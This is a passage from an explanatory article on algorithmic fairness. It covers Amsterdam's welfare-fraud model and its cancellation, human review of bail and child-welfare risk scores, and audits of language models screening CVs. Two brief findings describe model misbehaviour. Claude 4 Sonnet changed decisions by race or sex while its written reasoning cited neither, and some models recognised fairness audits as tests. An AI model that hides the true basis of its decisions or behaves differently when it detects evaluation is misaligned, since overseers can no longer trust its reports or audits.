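The base rates are not in the table, but they follow from it. The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of people who did not need investigating, 1 − p, so:

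p = 1 − false positive share / false positive rate

The share of applicants worth investigating works out to 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. Of 1,000 Dutch applicants, 470 would be worth investigating, and the model found 209 of them, or 44%. Of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 597 would be worth investigating, and it found 354, or 59%. The model was therefore more likely to flag non-Dutch applicants whether or not their applications had problems.

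Lighthouse Reports does not state which of the city's datasets these figures describe. The base rates suggest that they describe the past investigations used to train and test the model, where more than half the cases were investigation worthy. But the ratio of 1.29 also fits the 30% gap the audit reports for a later trial on recent applications. The base rates are far higher than the 7% that caseworkers normally flagged, so the percentages don't measure the risk an ordinary applicant faced.

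### Why the city chose the false positive share

Amsterdam decided that the model would be fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of each group. *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the City of Amsterdam's guide for its developers, recommends identifying the harm a system might do and choosing a fairness measure to match. For Smart Check, the main harm was an investigation without good cause, which can be stressful and delay a payment, and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought this measure focused too much on the efficiency of the model's predictions and not enough on their effect on vulnerable groups.

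The false positive share is also practical because an office can calculate it by checking only the people the model flags, then dividing the number of wrong flags in a group by the group's size. To calculate the false positive rate, the office also has to know how many of the people it never checked had done nothing wrong.

But wrongly flagging an equal share of each group doesn't treat honest applicants equally when base rates differ. Suppose the city had reduced the non-Dutch share in the table to 13.70%, the same as the Dutch one. Only 40% of non-Dutch applicants did not need investigating, compared with 53% of Dutch applicants, so the wrong flags would be spread over a smaller share of the non-Dutch group. The false positive rate would be 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones, so an honest non-Dutch applicant would still be about a third more likely to be flagged than an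 honest Dutch one.

Discrimination law does not clearly prescribe a measure of fairness. TU Eindhoven's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) notes that, despite several Dutch guidelines, lawyers and data scientists are often still unsure how far such measures overlap with the legal test for discrimination.

### Reweighting the records

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on applications received between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

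The city then measured its caseworkers' bias in the same way, which few institutions do before replacing people with a model. Unlike the model, the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Lighthouse Reports found that, overall, the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training, a method called reweighting. They gave more weight to Western applicants who had been investigation worthy and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to everyone else. Lighthouse Reports does not give the city's exact weights, but a standard formula has the same effect:

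weight = (share of cases in the group × share of cases with the label) / share of cases with both

Suppose the records contain 500 Western applicants, 200 of them labeled investigation worthy, and 500 non-Western applicants, 300 of them labeled investigation worthy. If nationality and the label were unrelated, each group would have 250 investigation-worthy cases. The formula gives each investigation-worthy Western case a weight of 250/200, or 1.25, and each investigation-worthy non-Western case a weight of 250/300, or 0.83. The remaining cases get weights of 0.83 for Western applicants and 1.25 for non-Western ones.

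In the weighted records, half of each group is labelled investigation worthy, so a feature that only indicates nationality no longer helps the model match the labels. The developers need each person's nationality to calculate the weights, but the finished model can score people without it. The method can't distinguish prejudice in the labels from a real difference between the groups, so it removes both.

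After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests it was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry for the model in the government's Algorithm Register, stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The correction worsened disparities that the city's chosen measure did not capture. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that gap grew too. The city had not checked for it because its bias analysis did not include whether applicants had children. The bias against men remained because the developers had tried to correct only bias by nationality.

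Lighthouse Reports describes this kind of trade-off as mathematically guaranteed, which slightly overstates it. The proof from the COMPAS dispute rules out equality on every measure at once, but several measures can still improve together. Flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants would have narrowed the first three gaps in the table but probably widened the one in false discovery rates.

### Opposition from welfare clients

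The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. In the autumn of 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. After two more meetings, the council still wanted the project stopped.

Its advice of March 2022 raised three main objections. Scoring people by year of birth, which the model did at that stage, was discriminatory. Processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. And the city was using algorithms on its citizens without enough transparency or democratic control. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, told the journalists, "We distrusted it from the start."

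The developers removed age and other variables that might discriminate, and continued the project. *Slimme Check* (2024), an account on the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, that uses the model's Dutch name, describes the council's input as valuable. The input was valuable for choosing features, but the council had advised against the project itself, and the city treated its advice as a list of improvements. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council's members would ever have agreed, because they feared another scandal like the one over childcare benefits.

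Research in other countries suggests that the council's distrust was not unusual among people on benefits. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between waiting for a human decision and getting a faster one from an AI system that wrongly rejected more applicants. Benefit recipients were more likely than others to reject the AI system. People who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

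Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected to reweighting for a different reason. Equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unequal results for migrant women, and correcting those could hide a bias against migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. Error rates are also harder to measure as the groups get smaller.

### The pilot

From April to August 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on new applications, although Lighthouse Reports dates the live trial from June. Çapkurt (2025) reports in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* that the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, or 26%. Staff then used a six-question checklist to decide which of these needed a full investigation. The application form told people about the model and let them opt out, but nobody did.

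The model's bias had reversed. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often.

Lighthouse Reports found that the number of investigations rose, while the chance that an investigation was justified barely changed. However, according to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city concluded in its evaluation that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Neither comparison is very strong, because the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not test both methods on the same applications as it had in 2022.

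The model probably flagged so many people because its threshold of 0.56 was too low. About half the cases in the training data were investigation worthy, so a score of 0.56 meant a chance slightly better than even. If only 7% of new applications are investigation worthy, and they otherwise resemble the training data, the odds behind every score have to be multiplied by 7/93, and a score of 0.56 means a chance of only about 9%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance, the city would then have needed a threshold of about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have been easy.

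The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. A change in base rates can make the shares of applicants wrongly flagged unequal even if the model stays the same, but in the earlier example it would have restored the bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the pilot found bias against Dutch ones. In that example, 13.70% of each group was wrongly flagged, and the false positive rates were 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for non-Dutch ones. If those rates persisted when only 7% of each group needed investigating, the model would wrongly flag 24% of Dutch applicants and 32% of non-Dutch ones.

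Something else must therefore have changed, but nobody has established what. The new applicants may have differed from the people in the old investigations. Staff also decided which flags counted as wrong, so their judgements could have affected the result.

Chance could also explain the gap between women and men. Suppose half of the 408 flags were wrong and half of the applicants were women. A 22% gap would then mean about 110 wrongly flagged women and 90 wrongly flagged men. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about one time in eight. The city's own bias analysis was inconclusive, which seems fair given so few cases. The pilot is good evidence that equal treatment in earlier tests did not guarantee equal treatment in use, but weaker evidence that the model had a lasting bias against women or Dutch people.

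### What the journalists could check

European data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that it knows of no earlier arrangement of this kind. The arrangement gave the journalists error figures for each group, which they had lacked in Rotterdam. The totals covered the original and reweighted models on three datasets: the training and test data, the 2022 trial and the pilot.

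The arrangement also required the journalists to trust the city not to supply wrong numbers. They saw no sign that it had, and the results largely agreed with internal reports. A more serious problem was that the city could not fully reproduce its own work. It could not recreate its original split of the records into training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall findings were the same.

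The totals also covered only one characteristic at a time, such as sex or nationality, so they could not settle de Zwart's concern about migrant women.

### The decision to stop

In early November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to end the project. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, announced that he was stopping the pilot. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

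Groot Wassink wrote to the council that the city could not rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt, a legal scholar and vice-chair of the city's Personal Data Commission, replied that nobody ever can. No model or caseworker could meet that standard. In her view the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable and how to minimise the undesirable kinds.

The project's supporters made a similar argument. De Koning wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on it, pointed out that stopping the project was also a decision, because it returned applicants to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured but never tried to correct. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why AI systems should meet a higher standard than people.

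That is a strong argument against treating the old process as neutral, but it is not enough to justify keeping the model. The reasons for replacing the caseworkers were greater accuracy and less bias, and the pilot had not clearly shown either. More testing could have been worthwhile if the city had corrected the threshold and run the model alongside the caseworkers, with no consequences for applicants. Van der Vliet agreed that the existing system discriminated and added that her council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to focus on the cost of living and on the paperwork that claimants face.

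Bodaar later ruled out using AI again to assess welfare applicants. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

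## 2016 to 2026: what people do with a recommendation

Officials often answer concerns about a biased system by saying that a person makes the final decision. Britain's benefits department says this about its fraud models, and Amsterdam's staff reviewed every application that Smart Check flagged. This safeguard works only if the person deciding can recognise a wrong recommendation and reject it. Researchers have found examples of people following biased recommendations, correcting them, and overriding them in ways that add a bias of their own.

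### Following biased advice

Experiments have found two opposite habits, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions. In algorithm aversion, people distrust a system after seeing it make a mistake, even if it does better than the human alternative. In automation bias, people defer to the system and miss errors they had the information to catch. Zuiderveen Borgesius adds that officials may follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility.

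In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington tested whether people would follow biased hiring advice. For jobs in 16 occupations, 528 participants reviewed five CVs at a time and picked three people to interview. Two applicants were white men, two were equally qualified men from one other ethnic group, and the fifth was an unqualified applicant included to disguise the study's purpose. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control the bias.

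Participants in this experiment who received no advice, or neutral advice, chose white and non-white applicants equally often. When the advice favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some followed biased advice even though they thought it was poor. However, the applicants were invented, and participants knew only what was in their CVs, so they had little basis for disagreeing with the advice.

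Laboratory studies of crime predictions found weaker effects. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes one study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, advice made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone. The review also cites an assessment that rated the overall evidence weak because more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias.

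### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Judges in Kentucky have had risk scores since 1976. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant must pay money bail to leave jail before trial. Starting in March 2011, court staff calculated the score from 12 questions, such as whether the defendant already had a pending case (seven points) or lacked a stable local address (two points). They told the judge by phone whether the total meant low, moderate or high risk, and the judge decided within a few minutes.

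In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. About 90% of cases qualified, but judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants this way. The law did not change how staff calculated the risk scores. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared about 131,000 bail decisions from before and after the change. Releases without money bail rose by about half among low- and moderate-risk cases. The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, so part of the rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised such releases by 30 to 40% for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off.

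Most of these judges already knew the risk level, so the recommendation gave them no new information about the defendant. Albright's explanation is that it gave them cover. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime has made a visible mistake, but nobody can show that a person held in jail would have behaved well (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail if

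p × m > d × c

Here p is the chance that the defendant will offend or miss court if released, and m is the blame the judge expects if that happens. The chance that money bail will keep the defendant in jail is d, and c is the burden on the judge of detaining someone.

Suppose d is 50%, c is 1 and m is 5. The judge sets money bail for anyone with a risk above 10%. If half the blame falls on the law, m drops to 2.5 and the cut-off rises to 20%. A defendant whose risk the judge still estimates at 15% is now released without money bail.

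Judges still rejected the recommendation in many cases. The Intercept (2020) reported that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. According to a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), the overall release rate would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations, but it rose by only 4. One likely reason the overall rate rose less than release without money bail is that some defendants would otherwise have paid their bail. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) found that even these changes faded as judges returned to their old habits.

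### Whose recommendations judges rejected

In an earlier paper, from 2019, Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants, as The Intercept reported. This is the clearest example of people adding their own bias, since the score had put both groups in the same category.

Stevenson, by contrast, found that the reform as a whole had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for regional trends. Judges in rural, mostly white counties changed their practice more than judges elsewhere, which helped white defendants. The two findings can both be true, because Albright compared individual bail decisions and Stevenson measured who stayed in jail. A black defendant in a county where judges ignored the law was worse off either way, but training judges to treat defendants equally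 would not help if the disparity came from differences between counties.

Judges who decide without a recommendation are not a neutral standard either. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* examined defendants in Miami and Philadelphia whom judges had released but come close to detaining. If judges applied the same risk standard to everyone, these borderline defendants would be rearrested at the same rate whatever their race. In a draft of the study, white defendants in this group were 19.8 percentage points more likely to be rearrested than black defendants, which means judges had accepted much higher risks when releasing white defendants.

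### Two randomised trials

When a study compares decisions before and after a reform, other changes can look like effects of the reform. Two American trials avoided this problem by giving judges a defendant's scores in only some cases, chosen effectively at random. In both trials, the scores came from the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history, but not race or sex. Each jurisdiction adds its own rules for turning the scores into a recommendation.

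In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff gave the judge the assessment if the case number was even. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analyses 1,891 cases from the first year. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. The table shows the percentage of cases with each combination of recommendation and decision. "Release" means release without cash bail.

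| Recommendation and decision | Dane, score hidden | Dane, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release recommended, judge agreed | 54.1 | 57.3 | 13.3 | 18.0 |
| Release recommended, judge was stricter | 9.4 | 7.4 | 52.7 | 46.1 |
| Stricter terms recommended, judge released | 20.7 | 17.1 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Stricter terms recommended, judge agreed | 15.8 | 18.2 | 29.0 | 30.3 |

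In both places, showing the score raised agreement by only about six percentage points. The Dane County judge agreed with the recommendation in most cases and was usually more lenient when disagreeing. Utah's judges disagreed with it in more than half of cases, and were harsher in about nine out of ten of those. Even when they saw the score, Utah's judges followed only 28% of the recommendations to release. The recommendation increased releases in Utah from 18% to 24% of cases but left the rate in Dane County at about 75%.

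More agreement does not mean better decisions. Measuring accuracy runs into the selective labels problem, but the random assignment offers a way round it. Let q be the share of all defendants who would commit a new offence if released, R the share who were released and offended, and G the share who were released and did not. The judge's errors are the people in R plus those who would have behaved well but got cash bail:

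error rate = R + (1 − q) − G

Random assignment should make q about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when one error rate is subtracted from the other. In the Dane County data, R was 22.4% with the score hidden and 21.3% with it shown, and G was 52.4% and 53.1%, respectively. The error rate was therefore just under two points lower with the score shown, a difference that chance could easily produce in a trial of this size.

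In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) also found no significant improvement, using a slightly updated version of the data. They estimated that always following the recommendation would have been less accurate than leaving decisions to the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved well. The judge's freedom to disagree therefore protected defendants in Dane County from an overly strict recommendation.

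Showing the judge the score had little effect on racial differences in Dane County but may have widened the gap between the sexes. The judge released 79% of women and 74% of men without cash bail when the score was hidden, and 84% and 72% when it was shown. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because the sample included just 400 women. The wider gap also may not have been unfair. Women in Broward County reoffended less often than men with the same COMPAS score, so a judge who treats women more leniently at a given score may be correcting an error.

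### Child-abuse calls in Allegheny County

The best-known evidence that people can correct a system comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers answer calls to a child-abuse hotline and decide whether to "screen in" a report, which means sending someone to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has used public records to give them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will later be removed from home. For the highest scores, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

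For some time, a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs, so some families got scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used the fault as a natural test, comparing the scores workers had seen with the correct ones. Workers were less likely to follow a wrong score than a correct one, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They did not know about the fault, but they could evidently tell from the caller's account and the family's records that the score did not fit.

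*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) used four years of decisions to calculate what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. The gap between the shares of black and white children screened in would have been 20%, but under the workers' actual decisions it was 9%. Workers told the researchers they considered the family's whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

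County officials objected that the comparison was hypothetical, since the tool had never decided alone. Rittenhouse, working with two of the tool's designers, instead compared outcomes before and after its introduction and found that the tool had reduced some racial disparities among investigated families. Both results can be true because workers with the tool can treat black and white families more equally than the tool would alone and more equally than workers did without it.

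The smaller gap does not prove that workers made better decisions. If the tool overestimated the risk in black families because poorer families appear more often in public records, workers were right to discount its scores. But if some of those children really were in more danger, workers may have missed them. Data on removals from home cannot fully settle the question, because an investigation itself makes a removal more likely.

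### Where a shortlist became unequal

Hiring involves a series of decisions, and an audit of the final result can miss what happened earlier. In August 2026 Galdón-Clavell published an audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, covering about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from 2017 to 2022. An agency analyst turns each vacancy into filters and keywords. TalentClue, a commercial platform, returns matching profiles, and the analyst picks a shortlist for the employer.

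Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The hiring figure comes from incomplete records, because the agency did not systematically collect employers' decisions. Disparities appeared at earlier stages, including matching, where women's profiles went to vacancies with an average minimum salary €1,147 lower than those for men's profiles. A gap remained within 15 of 20 sectors, so women's concentration in low-paid sectors could not fully explain the difference.

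Shortlisting added to the differences. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of matched candidates but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. In healthcare, where most matched candidates were women, their share rose. The effect also depended on the kind of job:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate relative to men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
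| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Age groups differed less in hiring than in shortlisting, though the data contained nobody aged 55 or over, possibly because someone had removed them from the records. The gap between the sexes in shortlisting narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9% in that period, which alone would shrink the gap. But the ratio of women's rate to men's also rose, from roughly 0.7 to nearly 0.9, so the overall fall cannot fully explain the narrower gap.

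The audit shows where women fell behind but not whether the analysts or the platform caused it. Analysts could filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency kept no record of the filters or keywords they used, and TalentClue did not disclose how it ranked people. The data also lacked candidates' qualifications and experience, so legitimate reasons may explain some of the differences.

### What reviewers need

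None of these studies varied the conditions of review one at a time, so the evidence about what helps comes from comparing places that also differ in other ways. The best-supported condition is that reviewers know something relevant that the system does not. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) studied bail judges, 62 of them according to *Man and machine*. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these overrides were no better than random. The other 10%, a small group, did better, apparently because they made good use of information the algorithm lacked, so extra information is useful only to people who can tell which parts of it matter.

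Reviewers also need time to use what they know. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of how American judges use risk scores, describes hearings that last two to five minutes. Longer hearings would plausibly help, but none of these studies tested this.

The authority to override recommendations made the corrections in Allegheny County possible, but it also allowed Kentucky's judges to treat black and white defendants differently. *Judging Risk* reports that judges in Harris County, Texas, overrode up to 66% of recommendations to release people. A federal court found their bail decisions arbitrary in practice and ruled that the county's bail system violated the constitutional right to due process. An agency that lets staff override a system should therefore record their reasons and compare overrides across groups, which Barcelona's agency could not do.

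Some overrides reflect a deliberate policy rather than a mistake. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that Virginia judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. But the judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending, because courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence.

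Feedback is the condition most often missing. Bail judges hear about the people they released who went on to offend, but they never find out which of the people they detained would have behaved well. They therefore learn to be harsher, with or without a system's recommendations. Barcelona's analysts got even less feedback, because employers did not routinely tell the agency whom they had hired.

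## 2023 to 2026: language models in hiring, and the law on unintended discrimination

Amazon trained its recruiting tool on ten years of old CVs. An employer today can give a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, a job advertisement and a stack of CVs and ask whom to interview. The employer doesn't need to supply its own hiring records, so it doesn't pass on any prejudice in its past decisions. But the model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and the employer cannot look up what the model learned about names, sexes or colleges.

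### How a language model comes to judge a CV

Developers build such a model in two main stages. First, a fitting procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model is good at predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. The text links groups of people to kinds of work, even though nobody labels any applicant as suitable or unsuitable. In *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of American rights groups, cites research finding that in internet text, terms like "computer programmer" appear closer to "man" and "homemaker" closer to "woman".

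In the second stage, people rate or compare the model's answers, and further training makes the answers they prefer more likely. Developers use this stage partly to reduce prejudice, and it may overcorrect. The employer's prompt, the instructions that accompany each CV, also influences the model's answers.

Some screening systems use an embedding model instead, which turns a document into a long list of numbers. The system then ranks CVs by how similar their numbers are to those of the job description:

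similarity = (j · c) / (|j| × |c|)

Here j is the list for the job and c is the list for the CV. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of entries in the same position, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the lists' overall size. If j is (3, 4) and c is (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Adding a name to the CV changes c slightly, which can be enough to move the CV up or down a ranking where many scores are close.

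### The paired-CV test

Researchers test these models much as Collier tested the program at St George's. They show the model the same CV under two names, or with some other sign of identity changed, and compare the answers. Social scientists had long used this method on human recruiters. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one American experiment with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered employers' contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

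Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the test on 14 models, using about 6,000 real job advertisements. Each model answered yes or no to the question of whether an applicant should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave the same answer to both applicants in 94% of the 24,024 pairs that differed by race. It accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443:

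gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

That is about the same gap as in the experiment with human recruiters.

A name can also suggest someone's education, income or citizenship, so race is not always the only cause of such a gap. The test misses any penalty that falls on every group. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared CVs with and without names, and one Gemini model rated an underqualified CV lower when it had a name, whether Black, Hispanic or white, than when it had none.

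### White names in 2024

The best-known result is from *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), which tested three embedding models by putting 120 names on 554 CVs and comparing the CVs with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of tests, while female names did better than male names in only 11.1%. Black male names did worst, scoring below those of other groups in up to 100% of tests.

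The 85.1% is the share of tests with a statistically significant difference, not the size of that difference. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used the same data to calculate the size for one of the models, comparing white men with Black men in the top 50 places. On average, the group with the lower selection rate was selected at 76% of the other group's rate. The ratio fell below 80%, a common American benchmark for discrimination, in 55% of the screenings, and below 67%, which corresponds to a split of 20 places to 30, in only 21%.

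The result also depended on which names the researchers chose. In one set, the white names were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, which roughly matches the two groups' shares of the American population. Other ways of matching names by frequency could reverse the majority preference to favour Black names. The models may have responded partly to how common a name is. Applicants with rare names are harmed either way, but this possibility makes the study weaker evidence that the models had learned a racial stereotype.

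### Preferences in the other direction

A year later, An, Huang and colleagues reported a different pattern in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025). They generated about 361,000 fictitious CVs with random qualifications and had five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score them from 0 to 100. All five gave women higher scores than comparable men, and many gave Black men lower scores than white men. The researchers' summary for VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), gives the figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

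| Applicants | Score compared with white men | Chance of scoring 80 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 |

Many applicants score close to the cut-off, so a shift of less than half a point out of 100 changes the outcome for some of them. The table also shows why testing for race alone can mislead. With equal numbers of men and women, Black applicants would average 0.04 points more than white men, and white applicants 0.11 points more. The 0.07-point gap would hide both the advantage for Black women and the much larger penalty for Black men.

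In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps, which consistently favoured Black and female applicants. The gaps were close to zero with simple prompts that warned the model against discrimination. When they kept the warnings but added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points appeared. In one open model, Mistral Small, the preference for Black applicants rose from 2 points to 11.

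The effect was hard to predict. Three leading commercial models favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points when the prompt included a description of Meta and the models answered only yes or no. The gap vanished when the models had to explain their reasoning first, and it returned when the prompt limited them to accepting the top 10% of candidates. Removing Meta's language about diversity, which Karvonen and Marks suspected was the cause, made little difference.

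The models' explanations did not reveal the bias either. For 63 CVs, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. A recruiter who checked the reasoning would have found a plausible case for each decision. Removing names would not fully solve the problem, because the models also favoured applicants who listed membership of an alumni network at Howard University or Morehouse College, two historically Black institutions.

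### Editing the model from inside

Karvonen and Marks had more success with a change to the model's internal calculations. Inside the model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, v. They averaged these lists for texts about white people and for texts about Black people and used the difference to find a direction, u, that separates the two. They then moved every list to the midpoint, b, between the two averages along that direction:

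v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Suppose the averages for the two groups are 2 and 6 along u, so b is 4. Lists that measure 5 and 3 both move to 4. The rest of the calculation can no longer use this measure to tell the applicants apart. The same method works for sex.

In the four open models they edited, the gaps usually fell below one point and always below 2.5, even when a college rather than a name indicated race. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two of the models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the others. The evidence for this remedy is better than the evidence for any prompt. But to use it, an employer needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell the use of their models over the internet do not normally give. The tests also left out the detailed job descriptions that a real screening would include.

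### Audits in 2026

Gao and colleagues' comparison of 14 models suggests that the direction of bias changed between generations. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2023 and the only one that significantly favoured white or male names. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black applicants (by up to 3.0 points) or women (by up to 5.8 points). Among OpenAI's models, the racial gap went from 2.1 points in favour of white names in 2023 to 0.6 points in favour of Black names in 2024, and GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap.

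Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later training first overcorrected a bias learned from the original text and then came closer to neutral. The figures fit this explanation, but the models also differed in size and original training data, and only one model represents the older end of the trend. The wording of the task also affects the results. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men when Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no, and women when An and colleagues asked for a score.

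In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests covered job applications, loans and emergency medicine, and asked for a rating, a yes or no, or a ranking of four people. None of the differences in the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the yes-or-no answers for Black and white names differed by about 0.2 percentage points. Being listed first improved a candidate's ranking by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any effect of race.

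When four identical profiles appeared side by side under different names, the models always ranked them equal. But when asked in a separate session what such a request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised other comparisons by varying the quality of the profiles, and the models then gave that explanation only 2% of the time. With extra data, the disguised hiring test was precise enough to rule out an average penalty of more than about 0.05 places in the ranking.

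This is good evidence that several current models treat names almost equally when the prompt is short and simple. Karvonen and Marks also found almost no bias under those conditions, but bias appeared when they added company descriptions or strict quotas, and Vohra and Ravikiran added neither. An employer would have to test the model with its own prompt, on CVs that vary in quality as real ones do.

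A model that treats applicants equally at the interview stage may still recommend unequal pay. Keita and colleagues had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in versions for women and men of six ethnic groups. The estimates were 1.0 to 2.8% higher for the male versions. Part of this gap came from the wording of the CVs, which described men as, for example, "technical" and women as "understanding". When the descriptions were identical, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four prompted to act as a senior expert.

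### Mobley v. Workday

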